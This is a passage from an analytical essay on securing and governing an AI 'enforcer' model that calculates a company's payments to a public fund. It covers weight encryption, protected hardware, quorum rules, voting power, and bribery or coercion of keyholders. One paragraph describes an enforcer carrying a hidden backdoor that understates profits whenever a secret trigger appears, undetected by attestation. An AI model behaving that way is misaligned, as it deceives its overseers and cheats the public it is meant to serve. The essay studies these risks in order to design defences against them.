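Signatures control which version of the enforcer the machines will run, but they don't stop anyone from copying it. To prevent copying, the fund could encrypt the weights with a key and divide that key among the nine keyholders. Dividing the weights themselves would be clumsy because each share would be as large as the model.

Keyholders give up more control when they agree to decrypt than when they agree to sign. Signing an update with six keys lets the machine load only that file, and the next update needs six new signatures. But once six keyholders unlock the weights, the machine holds them in usable form, and whoever controls the machine may be able to make a copy that works without anyone's further consent. Keyholders who change their minds can replace the encryption key, but this affects only the encrypted version.

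Keyholders can also decrypt jointly without assembling the key, each applying a separate share, as *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes. This protects the key, but decrypting the weights this way still produces a complete, unencrypted copy of them.

It isn't clear that the fund should keep the enforcer's weights secret. If they were public, outsiders could rerun the enforcer's calculations, and a copy could not move money if the bank accepted only orders signed by the genuine enforcer. The best argument for secrecy is that a company with its own copy could try thousands of ways of presenting its accounts and submit whichever produced the smallest payment. But preventing this would require hiding the weights from the company, which probably trained them.

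### Protected hardware

If the fund does want secrecy, it can decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the operator from seeing or altering what happens there. When the machine starts, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The keyholders' devices can check this measurement and release their shares only to a machine running the approved enforcer. The six keyholders then consent to one program's use of the weights without handing the weights to the computer's owner.

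This protection no longer has to slow a model much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same Nvidia B200 chips with protection on and off. In a well-configured system, protection reduced the speed of running a model by about 1–3%. Standard software not adjusted for the purpose lost 30–40% of its speed, and training on eight chips lost 10–13%. On the older H200 chip, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown shrinks as the chip handles longer inputs and more requests at once. An enforcer that reads one company's accounts might have few requests and so face the larger slowdown, but even a 40% loss would be acceptable on such a small workload.

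Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security. The fund would also need the company's cooperation. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI systems that companies run as online services. Customers could not on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. If the company is to run the enforcer, the original agreement therefore needs to require protected hardware, because the public will have no way to add it later.

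### Joint computation

Another approach never assembles the weights in one place. Several servers each hold a share of the weights and of the input, and they calculate the answer jointly by exchanging scrambled intermediate results. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), the security of this method depends on independent operators who do not collude. It therefore relies on the same kind of trust as the nine keys, except that the operators must be trustworthy at all times, not only when someone proposes a change.

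The method is also slow. *SecureRouter* (2026) gives the example of BERT, a small language model from 2018, which normally answers in under a second but can take more than 60 seconds under joint computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks on a laptop ran about 50 to 200 times slower even without network traffic.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports some of the better recent figures. Two servers took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. Each run used up 160 gigabytes of specially prepared random data. At that rate, a million tokens of company accounts would take about 46 hours and 2.5 million gigabytes of data, even if the enforcer read them in 64-token fragments, which are too short to make much sense of. The wait might be tolerable for a payment made once a quarter, but a model that small may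 not be good enough to detect hidden profits.

Ma and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the instructions and only try to learn more than they should. A company that ran one server and wanted the total to be too low would break that assumption. Their system hides the user's input and normally treats the weights as public, though it can be combined with methods that split the weights too.

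Fully homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets a server calculate on data it cannot read. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it to get the first token of an answer from an 8-billion-parameter model in 43 seconds. The server holds the weights unencrypted, so the system protects the person who asks the question but does not stop the operator from copying the model.

For now, protected hardware is the only one of these methods that could run a large enforcer at a reasonable cost.

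### What AI companies do now

AI companies already require more than one person's approval for some kinds of access. Under Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee requesting access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic was also limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that stealing them would take long enough to be noticed. A shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes two-party approval as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

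*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people access only while they need it and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists model weight security among their shared elements.

Anthropic's rule sets a threshold of two approvers, but it was designed to stop theft from the company, not to restrain it. If both approvers are employees, their managers can instruct or replace them. The standard also did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders who already have access to the weights or can request it, and those are the people a company would use if it decided to alter an enforcer.

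The details may have changed since May 2025, because Anthropic has adopted a new version of its safety policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. The fund would need both, and keyholders the company cannot dismiss.

### Where the chain can fail to bind

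The enforcer is trained before the keyholders take charge of it, and training usually leaves many saved versions behind. Encrypting the final version does not protect the earlier ones, and the company cannot prove that it has deleted them all, just as a former keyholder cannot prove that an old share has been deleted. If the key that signs payment orders exists only inside the approved machines, an old copy cannot send valid orders to the bank, but the company could still use one to test how the enforcer would respond to its accounts.

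The approved machines also depend on their manufacturer. Each has a root of trust, the hardware and built-in keys that determine which software it accepts. On many devices, the lowest layer of software needs only the manufacturer's signature. If the program that counts the keyholders' signatures belongs to that layer, the manufacturer could sign a replacement that accepts one signature, or none. Attestation also relies on the manufacturer's keys, so a dishonest manufacturer could vouch for software that the keyholders never approved. The manufacturer would in effect be a tenth keyholder who could act alone. Petrie and Aarne want an open design that outsiders can inspect, and estimate that designing such a processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. A fund of this size could afford that, though someone would still have to check that the factory followed the design.

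Protected hardware has weaknesses that are easier to exploit with physical possession of the machine than over a network. The people with physical access may not work for the company. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes whether Anthropic meets its own standard for protecting weights, and part of the discussion that followed concerned staff at partner organisations who can physically reach the machines.

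For promises about future behaviour, Petrie and Aarne want a casing that permanently disables the chip when someone tampers with it. This suits a promise not to train a dangerous model, because a disabled chip cannot train one. But if the chip runs an enforcer that makes payments, the company could stop the payments by tampering with the casing. The fund would need spare machines in places the company does not control, and each new host would then possess one.

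Even if no one tampers with the enforcer, it can only send instructions to a bank. In the car example, by contrast, Wang and colleagues can arrange for only the rule-checking program to have access to the brakes. A bank normally follows the instructions of the account's legal owner, and it must also obey the courts. If the company owns the entity that holds the account, the entity's directors can change who may give payment orders, and the bank will then ignore the enforcer's instructions even though they are correctly signed. Closing this gap requires a contract rather than cryptography. The account would have to belong to a body outside the company's control, and the bank would have to agree not to change the payment instructions without six keyholders' approval. The company would still have to deposit the money.

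All of these checks assume that the enforcer was free of hidden behaviour when the keyholders received it. The attackers Zhou and colleagues consider include people who plant such behaviour in a model through its training data or its saved versions. An enforcer with a hidden loyalty to the company could calculate profits correctly in every test but understate them whenever the accounts contain a signal that only the company knows. The fingerprint would confirm that all nine keyholders had the same file, and attestation would confirm that the machine was running it, but neither would reveal the loyalty. Shared custody would then protect the company, because removing the hidden behaviour would take six signatures, and four keyholders who doubted the evidence, or pretended to, could block the removal.

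## How the choice of quorum distributes power

Four keyholders can block a repair to the enforcer only because the fund's founders set the threshold at six. Blocking would take five keyholders with a threshold of five, and one with a threshold of nine. Economists and political scientists study such rules as voting games, which describe only which groups could get their way, not what the members want.

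In a voting game, a *winning coalition* is any group whose agreement is enough to act, which in the fund means a quorum. A veto holder is a keyholder who forms a blocking coalition alone. A *dictator* can act alone and can stop everyone else from acting. Nine keyholders can form 512 different groups, including the empty group. Under the six-of-nine rule, 130 of these groups can change the enforcer, and 382 can block a change, including those 130.

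Raising the threshold to seven would mean that only 46 groups of keyholders could change the enforcer, while 466 could block a change. At nine, only the full board could make a change, so every keyholder would have a veto. At one, any keyholder could rewrite the enforcer alone, but none would be a dictator, because the others could rewrite it again.

### The cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which threshold a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will have to decide. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs. External costs are what the person expects to lose when others make decisions against their interests. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity because the person can veto anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and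 effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people must agree. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two, and it need not be a simple majority.

Decision costs climb steeply near unanimity because each keyholder becomes harder to replace. Suppose six of the fund's keyholders want to close a loophole, and one of them demands a favour in return for signing. The other five can turn to one of the remaining three keyholders instead. If all nine had to sign, they would have to grant the favour or give up, and every other keyholder could make a similar demand. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards in such a group to go to its most stubborn members. Dictatorship has the lowest decision costs, as they note in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

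Their argument also supports the different thresholds that Petrie and Aarne suggest for different changes. Someone who could lose property would accept slow bargaining in exchange for a near-veto, so cutting the public's share should require more signatures than moving the payment date by a day.

But their calculation assumes that the people who bear the costs are among those who must agree, and most of the public has no key. Nine keyholders could agree unanimously to cut the public's share and divide the savings among themselves. A higher threshold helps the public only if at least one of the extra keyholders required would refuse on its behalf.

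Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, study a similar trade-off for someone who protects digital money with several keys. A thief might collect enough keys to take the money, but the owner might also lose too many to spend it. If *τ* is the threshold as a fraction of all the keys, they assume that the owner has enough keys with probability 1 − *aτ*²/2, and the thief with probability 1 − *bτ*²/2. The threshold that minimises the owner's expected loss is then

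*τ* = √((*b* − *a*)/*ab*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, this gives 0.77, or roughly seven keys out of nine. The exact number depends on curves chosen for convenience. Putting the keys in a safe raises *b*, and engraving them on fireproof metal lowers *a*. Both changes make a higher threshold better, even though safer keys might seem to justify a lower one. Owners lose keys over long periods, so the best threshold usually falls, unless the thief's chances grow much faster than the owner's shrink.

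Losing too many keys is as bad as theft for a Bitcoin owner, because nobody can then spend the money. The harm to the fund depends on what the enforcer does when nobody can sign.

### What happens when nobody signs

Suppose the enforcer runs until six keyholders sign a change to it. Anyone who wants to stop the payments this way must find six willing signers, and the public keeps getting paid while the keyholders argue. If the enforcer instead needs six signatures each year to keep running, any four keyholders can end the promised payments by refusing to sign. They don't have to agree on a replacement or even intend the result. Four people who are ill, locked out of their devices or waiting for legal advice would have the same effect.

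Both versions have a threshold of six, but raising it has opposite effects. If the fund required eight signatures, changing a permanent enforcer would take eight keyholders, while two could block the renewal of a temporary one. Whether an enforcer continues or expires by default therefore matters more than whether the threshold is six or seven.

The European Union faced this problem with about €210 billion of frozen Russian central bank assets. According to *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy, all 27 member states had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so any one government could end it by withholding its consent. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, which the Council of the European Union adopted on 12 December 2025, keeps the assets frozen until a qualified majority of governments votes to release them, so one government can no longer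 end the freeze alone.

The Council also made this switch by qualified majority, using a treaty article meant for economic emergencies. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the step unlawful, and Russia's central bank has asked the EU's court to annul it, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). The fund would have to guard against changes to its default as carefully as changes to its list of signers. If six keyholders could introduce annual renewal, they could give any four the power to end the payments, even if it took eight signatures to cut the public's share directly.

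A permanent enforcer has a related weakness, because keyholders may need to act to prevent harm. L2BEAT, which assesses the security of networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, describes a version of this weakness in its *Stages update*. The foundation behind one such network, OP Mainnet, could switch off the network's public system for catching false records, then submit a record that assigned users' money to the foundation. A council of 13 could overturn the record, but only if ten members acted within seven days, so the foundation would need just four members to do nothing. If the council had required all 13 signatures, one inactive member would have been enough.

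The company in the fund could use its unmonitored affiliate in a similar way. Six keyholders could approve a definition of profit that covered the affiliate, but any four could block the change by not signing, which would leave the affiliate outside the definition.

One remedy is to make harmful actions expire unless a quorum supports them. L2BEAT accepts emergency pauses by a small group only if the pauses end automatically and the group must wait before imposing another. Scroll, another Ethereum network, let a small group pause the network indefinitely and at first required a majority of its council to lift the pause. It then let a minority of the council lift the pause too, according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*. The fund could make pauses in payments expire as well, so that a long pause would need continuing support.

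If the fund does need a renewal rule, for instance to make an operator install updates, renewing the enforcer should take fewer signatures than altering it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, suggests that a smaller group could extend the current rules when the full set of approvers cannot agree on new ones. If three of the fund's nine keyholders could renew the enforcer, seven would have to refuse before it lapsed, and if one signature were enough, all nine would have to refuse.

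When renewal is this easy, a lone ally of the company could secretly extend the old version, with its loophole, after six keyholders had approved a repair. The companion report suggests making the machines prove which version they run, or building the approvers' signing devices so that they cannot approve two conflicting versions. It also mentions that letting a minority withhold renewal might help by allowing that minority to demand a fairer distribution of benefits, though this would give no leverage over a company that wanted the payments to stop.

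### The odds of corruption and loss

Suppose each of the nine keyholders has a one-in-ten chance of becoming corrupt over some period, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance that exactly six become corrupt is

84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³,

where 84 is the number of ways to choose six people from nine. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine gives about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000. If each keyholder instead has a one-in-ten chance of losing their key, the chance that at least four do so is about 0.8%, or 1 in 120.

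| Signatures required | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Keyholders needed to block | Chance that at least this many lose their keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.000008% | 2 | 22.5% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 1 | 61.3% |

With a six-of-nine quorum, losing too many keys to reach six signatures is about 130 times as likely as having a corrupt quorum. Under a renewal rule that also required six signatures, that loss would end the payments, so accidental key loss would be a far greater danger than collusion. With a permanent enforcer, the payments would continue, but nobody could repair the enforcer.

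Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of Ethereum, uses the same method in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* to assess councils that can override a network's software. He also gives each member a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that at least four members of a seven-person council fail is 0.27%, and the chance that at least six members of an eight-person council fail is only 0.002%. But three or more failures would stop the eight-person council from acting, and the chance of that is 3.8%. Buterin warns that these figures assume members fail independently, but they could collude or fall to the same threat or hack.

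Suppose that in the fund example, five of the nine keyholders answer to one authority, such as a government that can dismiss them all, and have a one-in-ten chance of becoming corrupt together. If they do, a corrupt quorum needs only one of the other four. The chance that at least one of those four is corrupt is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the chance of a corrupt quorum is a tenth of that, or 3.4%. This is more than 500 times the figure for nine independent keyholders, although the number of keys and the threshold are the same. If the five also lose their keys together, for instance because the authority confiscates them, the chance of a lockout rises from 0.8% to 10%.

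Adding keys does little to help. With 18 keyholders, ten of them under one authority, and a threshold of 12, the chance of a corrupt quorum is still 1.9%. Five independent keyholders with a threshold of three have a 0.9% chance of a corrupt quorum and the same chance of a lockout. The fund would be safer with those five than with nine keyholders, five of whom answer to the same boss.

The one-in-ten figure is only illustrative, and the true figure would be hard to estimate. A company looking for six willing keyholders would also choose whom to approach, so treating corruption as random probably understates the risk. The keyholders' independence is hard to check too. Nine keyholders from nine organisations may still use devices from the same supplier, depend on the same donor or live under the same government.

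### Shares of votes and shares of power

The company that finances the fund might ask for more votes than the other keyholders, but the number of votes is a poor guide to power. From 1958, the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) analyses the rule that a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had almost 6% of the votes but no power. As *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains, its vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of the others had an even number.

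The Shapley–Shubik index measures this kind of power. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) defines it as a member's chance of being pivotal, meaning that its votes bring the total up to the threshold when members join a coalition one at a time in random order. Luxembourg never affects the result, so it can be left out. Belgium was then pivotal only if the members before it had exactly ten votes, which required the Netherlands and two of the large countries. This happens in 18 of the 120 orders, so Belgium's index is 15%. The Netherlands also gets 15%, each large country gets 23.3%, and Luxembourg gets zero.

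The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that a member could turn into losing ones by leaving. It gives Belgium 14%, each large country 24% and Luxembourg zero again. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) notes that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices are often close but can differ widely. Banzhaf's is meant to measure influence over the outcome, while Shapley and Shubik's is closer to the share of a prize that a member could expect. The Shapley-Shubik index may therefore be the better guide if the worry is keyholders dividing the public's money.

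Equal votes can also give a misleading picture of power. If one authority controls five of the fund's nine keyholders, they act as a single player with five votes, alongside four players with one vote each. That player is pivotal in every order except those in which it comes first, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 80%, although it has only 56% of the keys. Each of the others has an index of 5%. The authority also has a veto, because the other four keyholders cannot reach the quorum of six without it.

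Four of the fund's nine votes would be enough for a veto. In general, a party can block alone once it has *n* − *k* + 1 votes. The companion report on hardware guarantees gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few, since a party with three votes would leave the others with the six they need to act. The same report predicts that major states will insist on a veto in any international version, because the others could otherwise combine against them.

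Power indices treat every order in which keyholders might approve a change as equally likely, though a trade union and the company may seldom want the same change. They also give nine independent keyholders a ninth of the power each, whether the threshold is one, six or nine. They therefore measure how keyholders share power among themselves, but not how much power the group has over the public.

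### Consent from each group

A custody rule can also specify where the signatures must come from. The nineteenth-century American politician John C. Calhoun called a version of this the "concurrent majority". As Rice (1991) describes it in *John C. Calhoun*, each interest that a government might harm would have to consent separately, for instance through its own majority. Such a rule protects the groups that the people who write it choose to recognise. Calhoun was defending the slaveholding South, and would have given a veto to slaveholders but not to the people they enslaved.

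The fund could divide its keys among three promisers from the company, three beneficiaries representing the public and three outsiders, such as judges, and require two signatures from each group. A change would still need six signatures, but only 27 of the 84 sets of six keyholders would qualify. This rule would prevent the promisers and outsiders from cutting the public's share without any beneficiary's consent, which the plain six-of-nine rule would allow.

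If all nine keyholders are independent and equally likely to become corrupt, the group rule lowers the chance of a corrupt quorum only from 0.006% to 0.002%. It helps much more if the company has already decided to renege and controls its own three keys. The plain rule then fails if any three of the other six keyholders are corrupt, a 1.6% chance. The group rule fails only if two beneficiaries and two outsiders are corrupt, a 0.08% chance. However, the group rule also lets any two members of the same group block a change, and the chance that lost keys will prevent one rises from 0.8% to 8.2%.

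Some blockchain networks use a simpler rule that reserves enough keys for outsiders to block a change. Base, a network run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, describes a standard that requires at least eight participants, a quorum of at least 75% and a blocking group outside the main operator. The last condition can provide weak protection. If the company controlled five of the fund's nine keys, the four outsiders could block a change only if all of them refused. This has the same structure as the example with a 3.4% chance of a corrupt quorum.

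A second body needs different members to act as a check on the first. An Arbitrum proposal on Goverland, a site for following votes in blockchain organisations, describes a network in which seven of 12 keyholders could approve an upgrade after a delay. A body with a higher threshold was supposed to stop malicious upgrades, but it had the same 12 members. If seven of them agreed on a malicious upgrade, the other five could not meet the higher threshold needed to stop it.

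If the beneficiaries have a veto, the public's share can't be cut without approval from their representatives. If the company were close to collapse, the representatives might accept a smaller share to keep some money coming, which would be a renegotiation rather than a broken promise. Otherwise, at least two of them would have to betray the people they represent. The veto also gives the representatives bargaining power, since they could refuse to approve a new signature scheme until the company raised the public's share from 10% to 15%, even if the old scheme was becoming unsafe.

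The promisers' veto is a bigger problem, because two of the company's keyholders could stop the fund from closing the loophole around the affiliate. The fund could require separate consent only from the group that stands to lose, so that cuts would need the beneficiaries' approval and increases would need the promisers'. But the company would call a wider definition of profit an increase, while the public would call it a repair, so someone would have to decide which it was.

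The fund should not require each group's consent for renewal, even if it requires that consent for changes. Otherwise, two of the company's keyholders could end the promise by declining to sign.

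## How a coalition can assemble a quorum, and what deters it

The threshold determines which groups of keyholders can cut the public's share. Whether a group tries depends on what its members stand to gain and what consequences they could face.

### Dividing the money

Suppose the fund owes the public $10 billion this year, and the nine keyholders consider redirecting it to themselves. If all nine share it equally, each gets about $1.1 billion. But six signatures are enough, so six keyholders could leave out the other three and get about $1.7 billion each.

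Each of those six has reason to worry that others will defect, because the three outsiders can offer three of them 20% each and keep 13.3% each for themselves. Everyone in the new group would be better off, but the three keyholders left out can then make a counteroffer.

With nine keyholders and a threshold of six, no division of the money is stable. The three best-paid keyholders together always get at least a third of the total, so the other six get at most two-thirds. Those six are a quorum and could take all of it. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group could improve on by acting alone the *core*, and here it is empty.

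The core, the set of stable divisions that no coalition can improve on, would not be empty if somebody held a veto. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's lecture slides *The Core* give the example of a parliament whose four parties have 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats and must divide $100 million. If a bill needs 51 votes, no division is stable. If it needs 80, nothing can pass without the two largest parties, and any division that gives those two the whole sum is stable. The lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games* prove the general rule. If a player has no veto, the others can win without that player, so they can improve on any division that gives that player something.

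A veto would therefore settle the keyholders' dispute over the money by giving all of it to the veto holder. If the company held four of the nine keys, it would need only two more signatures, and the other five keyholders would have to compete to supply them in return for a share. If a court held the veto and refused to sign, nobody could take the money.

Without a veto holder, the empty core does little to protect the public. The keyholders could not agree on a lasting way to divide the money, but they could still take it every year with different partners.

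### Why a coalition might hold back

A keyholder who looks further ahead may hesitate to exclude others for fear of being next. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this fear in a ruling group, such as a military junta, where any sufficiently powerful subgroup can expel the rest for good. Each member wants as much power as possible but prefers a small share to none, and no member can make a binding promise to spare another.

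Suppose the members have almost equal power, and a subgroup needs more than half of the group's power to expel the others. Whether a group is stable depends on what would happen to the smaller groups inside it:

- A group of two is unstable, because the slightly stronger member can expel the other.
- A group of three is stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next to go and so refuses to help.
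- Groups of four, five and six are unstable, because three members can have more than half the power, expel the rest and then be safe.
- A group of seven is stable. Expelling anyone takes at least four members, and the resulting group of four, five or six would soon shrink to three. The members who would lose their places refuse to join, and the remaining three are too few to act.

A group of nine therefore shrinks to seven and stops there. According to a later paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Gordon Tullock, co-author of *The Calculus of Consent*, had expected a junta to keep shrinking until one man was left.

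The number seven depends on the members' relative power and the share needed to expel someone. If all members had exactly equal power and expulsion took more than half of them, a pair would be stable, because neither could expel the other. The stable sizes would then be one, two, four and eight, so nine members would lose only one. If expulsion took two-thirds of the current members, the stable sizes would be one, two, four and seven, so nine would again shrink to seven.

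The fund's rule is less reassuring, because its threshold stays at six however many keyholders remain. Six of them could remove the other three from the list of signers. Each of the six would then have a veto over any further removal, so none would need to fear being next. Requiring the board to refill empty seats would help only if the six could not choose the replacements.

The fear also matters less if the prize arrives all at once, because a keyholder who can take $1.7 billion immediately may not mind losing a seat later. A coalition also doesn't have to expel anybody, since it can take the money and the other three keyholders cannot use their keys to stop it.

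### Buying signatures that don't matter

The company may prefer to pay keyholders to sign a cut rather than let them divide the public's money. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from others may be able to buy a whole committee for almost nothing, so six signatures may not cost more than one.

In Dal Bó's example, a developer wants to buy a shared green area from three neighbours at a very low price. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbours oppose it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three pennies.

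The same offer would work on the fund. Suppose each keyholder would regard a cut in the public's share as a personal loss worth $1 million. The company promises each of them $1 for signing, and another $1 million if the signature is decisive. There are three cases to consider:

- If fewer than five others sign, the cut fails whatever this keyholder does, so signing earns a dollar.
- If six or more others sign, the cut goes through anyway, and signing again earns a dollar.
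- If exactly five others sign, this signature is decisive. The keyholder loses $1 million and receives $1,000,001.

Signing leaves each keyholder a dollar better off in every case, so all nine sign. The company pays $9, and the keyholders bear losses they value at $9 million. Promising one another beforehand to refuse wouldn't prevent this, because each would still gain a dollar by breaking the promise. The company needs to make only seven offers, because with seven keyholders signing, the cut would pass even if any one of them refused.

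If the company could offer only a fixed sum for each signature, it would have to compensate six keyholders in full. That would cost just over $6 million, which is still little for a company trying to keep billions.

The cheaper scheme works only under certain conditions. The rule can't require unanimity, because each signature would then be decisive and the company would owe each of the nine keyholders $1 million. The keyholders must also believe that the company would pay the million if it owed it. Dal Bó assumes a single briber and finds that competing offers remove the briber's advantage, though that advantage can survive if competing costs a rival even a little. The public is the natural rival here, but its members would have to find out about the bribe in time, organise and raise money.

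The voters in the model also choose simultaneously. If keyholders instead signed publicly one after another, they would know when five had signed and the next signature would be decisive. The company could avoid this by collecting signatures privately until a deadline and submitting them only if it had at least seven.

Most importantly, the company must be able to see who signed. Anyone can see this with a multisignature. A threshold signature hides the signers from the public, but FROST's coordinator receives each holder's part of the signature separately, and the company might well be the coordinator for a change it proposed.

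### What raises the price

Visible signatures can also make bribery more expensive. A keyholder who would lose a job or a reputation for signing suffers that loss whether or not the signature is decisive, so the company has to compensate each keyholder it bribes. If exposure costs each keyholder $200,000, buying seven harmless-looking signatures costs $1.4 million instead of $7.

Dal Bó recommends secret votes unless personal accountability is strong and the people doing the judging are well informed. In the fund, accountability would have to be very strong. Suppose a public unable to see who signed would blame all nine keyholders equally if a cut went through. By the model's arithmetic, visible signatures would then be as expensive to buy as secret ones only if exposure harmed a keyholder at least six times as much as the cut itself. Otherwise, visibility helps the briber more than it deters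 the keyholders.

Visibility also lets the public dismiss the guilty keyholders and keep the others, so the board should improve over time. The case for a multisignature is therefore strongest when the keyholders have public careers to lose, as judges do, and weaker when they are obscure officials about to retire.

Before any offer arrives, keyholders could also each sign a contract to pay the others a large penalty for approving a cut. A briber would then have to cover the penalty. Dal Bó sees political parties partly as a way to enforce such pacts. Alternatively, before considering a proposal, the committee could hold a secret vote on whether to require unanimity. If any one member could force the switch, the briber would have to compensate everyone. But every member could then veto any proposal, including repairs.

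Later theory suggests that a briber may gain by paying more members than the rule requires. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the extra bribes make each member less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller payment. The paper applies this to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, tried to convince jurors that he had already bribed the others. In the fund, a keyholder who heard that five others had agreed to sign would see their own signature as decisive, but would see it as harmless if they heard that seven had agreed.

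### Threats and automatic bribes

Dal Bó assumes that the briber can reward voters but not take anything from them. A government can do both. It can threaten a keyholder with prosecution, a tax investigation or the loss of a licence, and if everyone complies, it never has to carry out the threat. Coercion therefore takes few resources even under a rule that defeats bribery. With a threshold of nine, a briber has to compensate all nine keyholders, but a government with power over all nine only has to make them believe its threats.

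A government can also assemble a quorum without threatening nine keyholders separately. If six of them work for institutions it funds, it can replace the heads of those institutions. It can seize signing devices, order a software supplier to copy the keys, or forbid a keyholder to tell anyone about the order. A keyholder's courage helps against some of these methods but not against the seizure of a device. A PIN makes a seized device harder to use, though a keyholder in custody may reveal it.

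Private bribers can use protected hardware to make their offers more believable. In 2018, the computer scientist Philip Daian and colleagues described vote-buying programs called "Dark DAOs". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain. In a Dark DAO, a voter puts the voting key inside protected hardware of the kind that might run the enforcer. A program there casts the votes that a buyer is paying for and releases the payment automatically. Attestation lets the buyer check that the program controls the key, while outsiders see an ordinary vote.

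This removes two obstacles to Dal Bó's scheme, because the buyer can verify each vote and the voter does not have to trust the buyer. A keyholder could even rent out a key for one type of change and keep using it normally for everything else. The fund could make this harder by issuing signing devices that create their own keys and never release them, but a keyholder could still hand the device to the buyer or sign personally for cash.

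### Identifying the culprits

Cryptographers can produce evidence against keyholders who misuse their keys in several ways. The most direct is an *accountable threshold signature*, which reveals which *k* holders signed. A multisignature is the simplest kind. Other kinds produce one short signature and let a designated tracer identify the signers, whose names stay hidden until there is a complaint. The public then has to rely on the tracer, who might also take a bribe.

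An accountable signature is good evidence of which keys approved a particular change. Its usefulness depends on each keyholder having controlled their own key and on someone outside the coalition eventually seeing the signature. It does not show who paid for the signature, and it is no help if the keyholders use their shares to decrypt something instead of signing.

If the fund encrypted the enforcer's weights, a quorum could misuse its power to decrypt them. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, point out that in existing systems a quorum can sell a working decryption key without risk, because the key reveals nothing about who supplied it. Tracing would help deter such sales by making it possible to identify sellers from the key. It would not help if six keyholders decrypted the weights themselves and sold the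 resulting file, because there would be no sold key to examine.

Traceable secret sharing deals with smaller groups that sell their shares. Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced it in 2021, and Boneh, Partap and Rotem strengthened the definition in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). Hoffmann writes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that the size of the original scheme's shares grew with the square of the secret's length, and that the 2024 paper gave the first practical versions.

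In the 2024 definition, the sellers build a "reconstruction box", a program that contains their shares and outputs the secret once the buyer supplies the missing ones. An investigator who obtains the box can test it with false shares and work out whose shares are inside. Suppose, in the earlier example with five holders, a threshold of three and the secret 7, that a box contains two shares. When the investigator supplies holder 3's true share, 10, the box outputs 7. The investigator then supplies 11 instead. If the box contains the shares of holders 1 and 2, it outputs 8, because holder 3's share has a weight of 1 in that group. If it contains those of holders 1 and 4, the weight is −2 and the output is 5. Each of the six possible pairs gives a different output.

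A practical scheme must also handle boxes designed to fail some of the time, and it must produce evidence that the investigator could not have fabricated. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) extended such schemes to any rule that a simple circuit can express, provided that additional consent never turns an approval into a refusal. One such rule requires two signatures from each of three groups. Farràs and Guiot (2026) continue this work in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* with stronger definitions of traceability.

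For the fund, tracing might deter up to five keyholders from selling their shares to a company that already had the sixth. But somebody would have to obtain the box, which the company would have good reason to hide. Tracing also fails once six keyholders collude, because they can reconstruct the key and sell it instead of building a box. The key is the same number whichever six produced it, so it doesn't identify them.

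### Paying keyholders to inform

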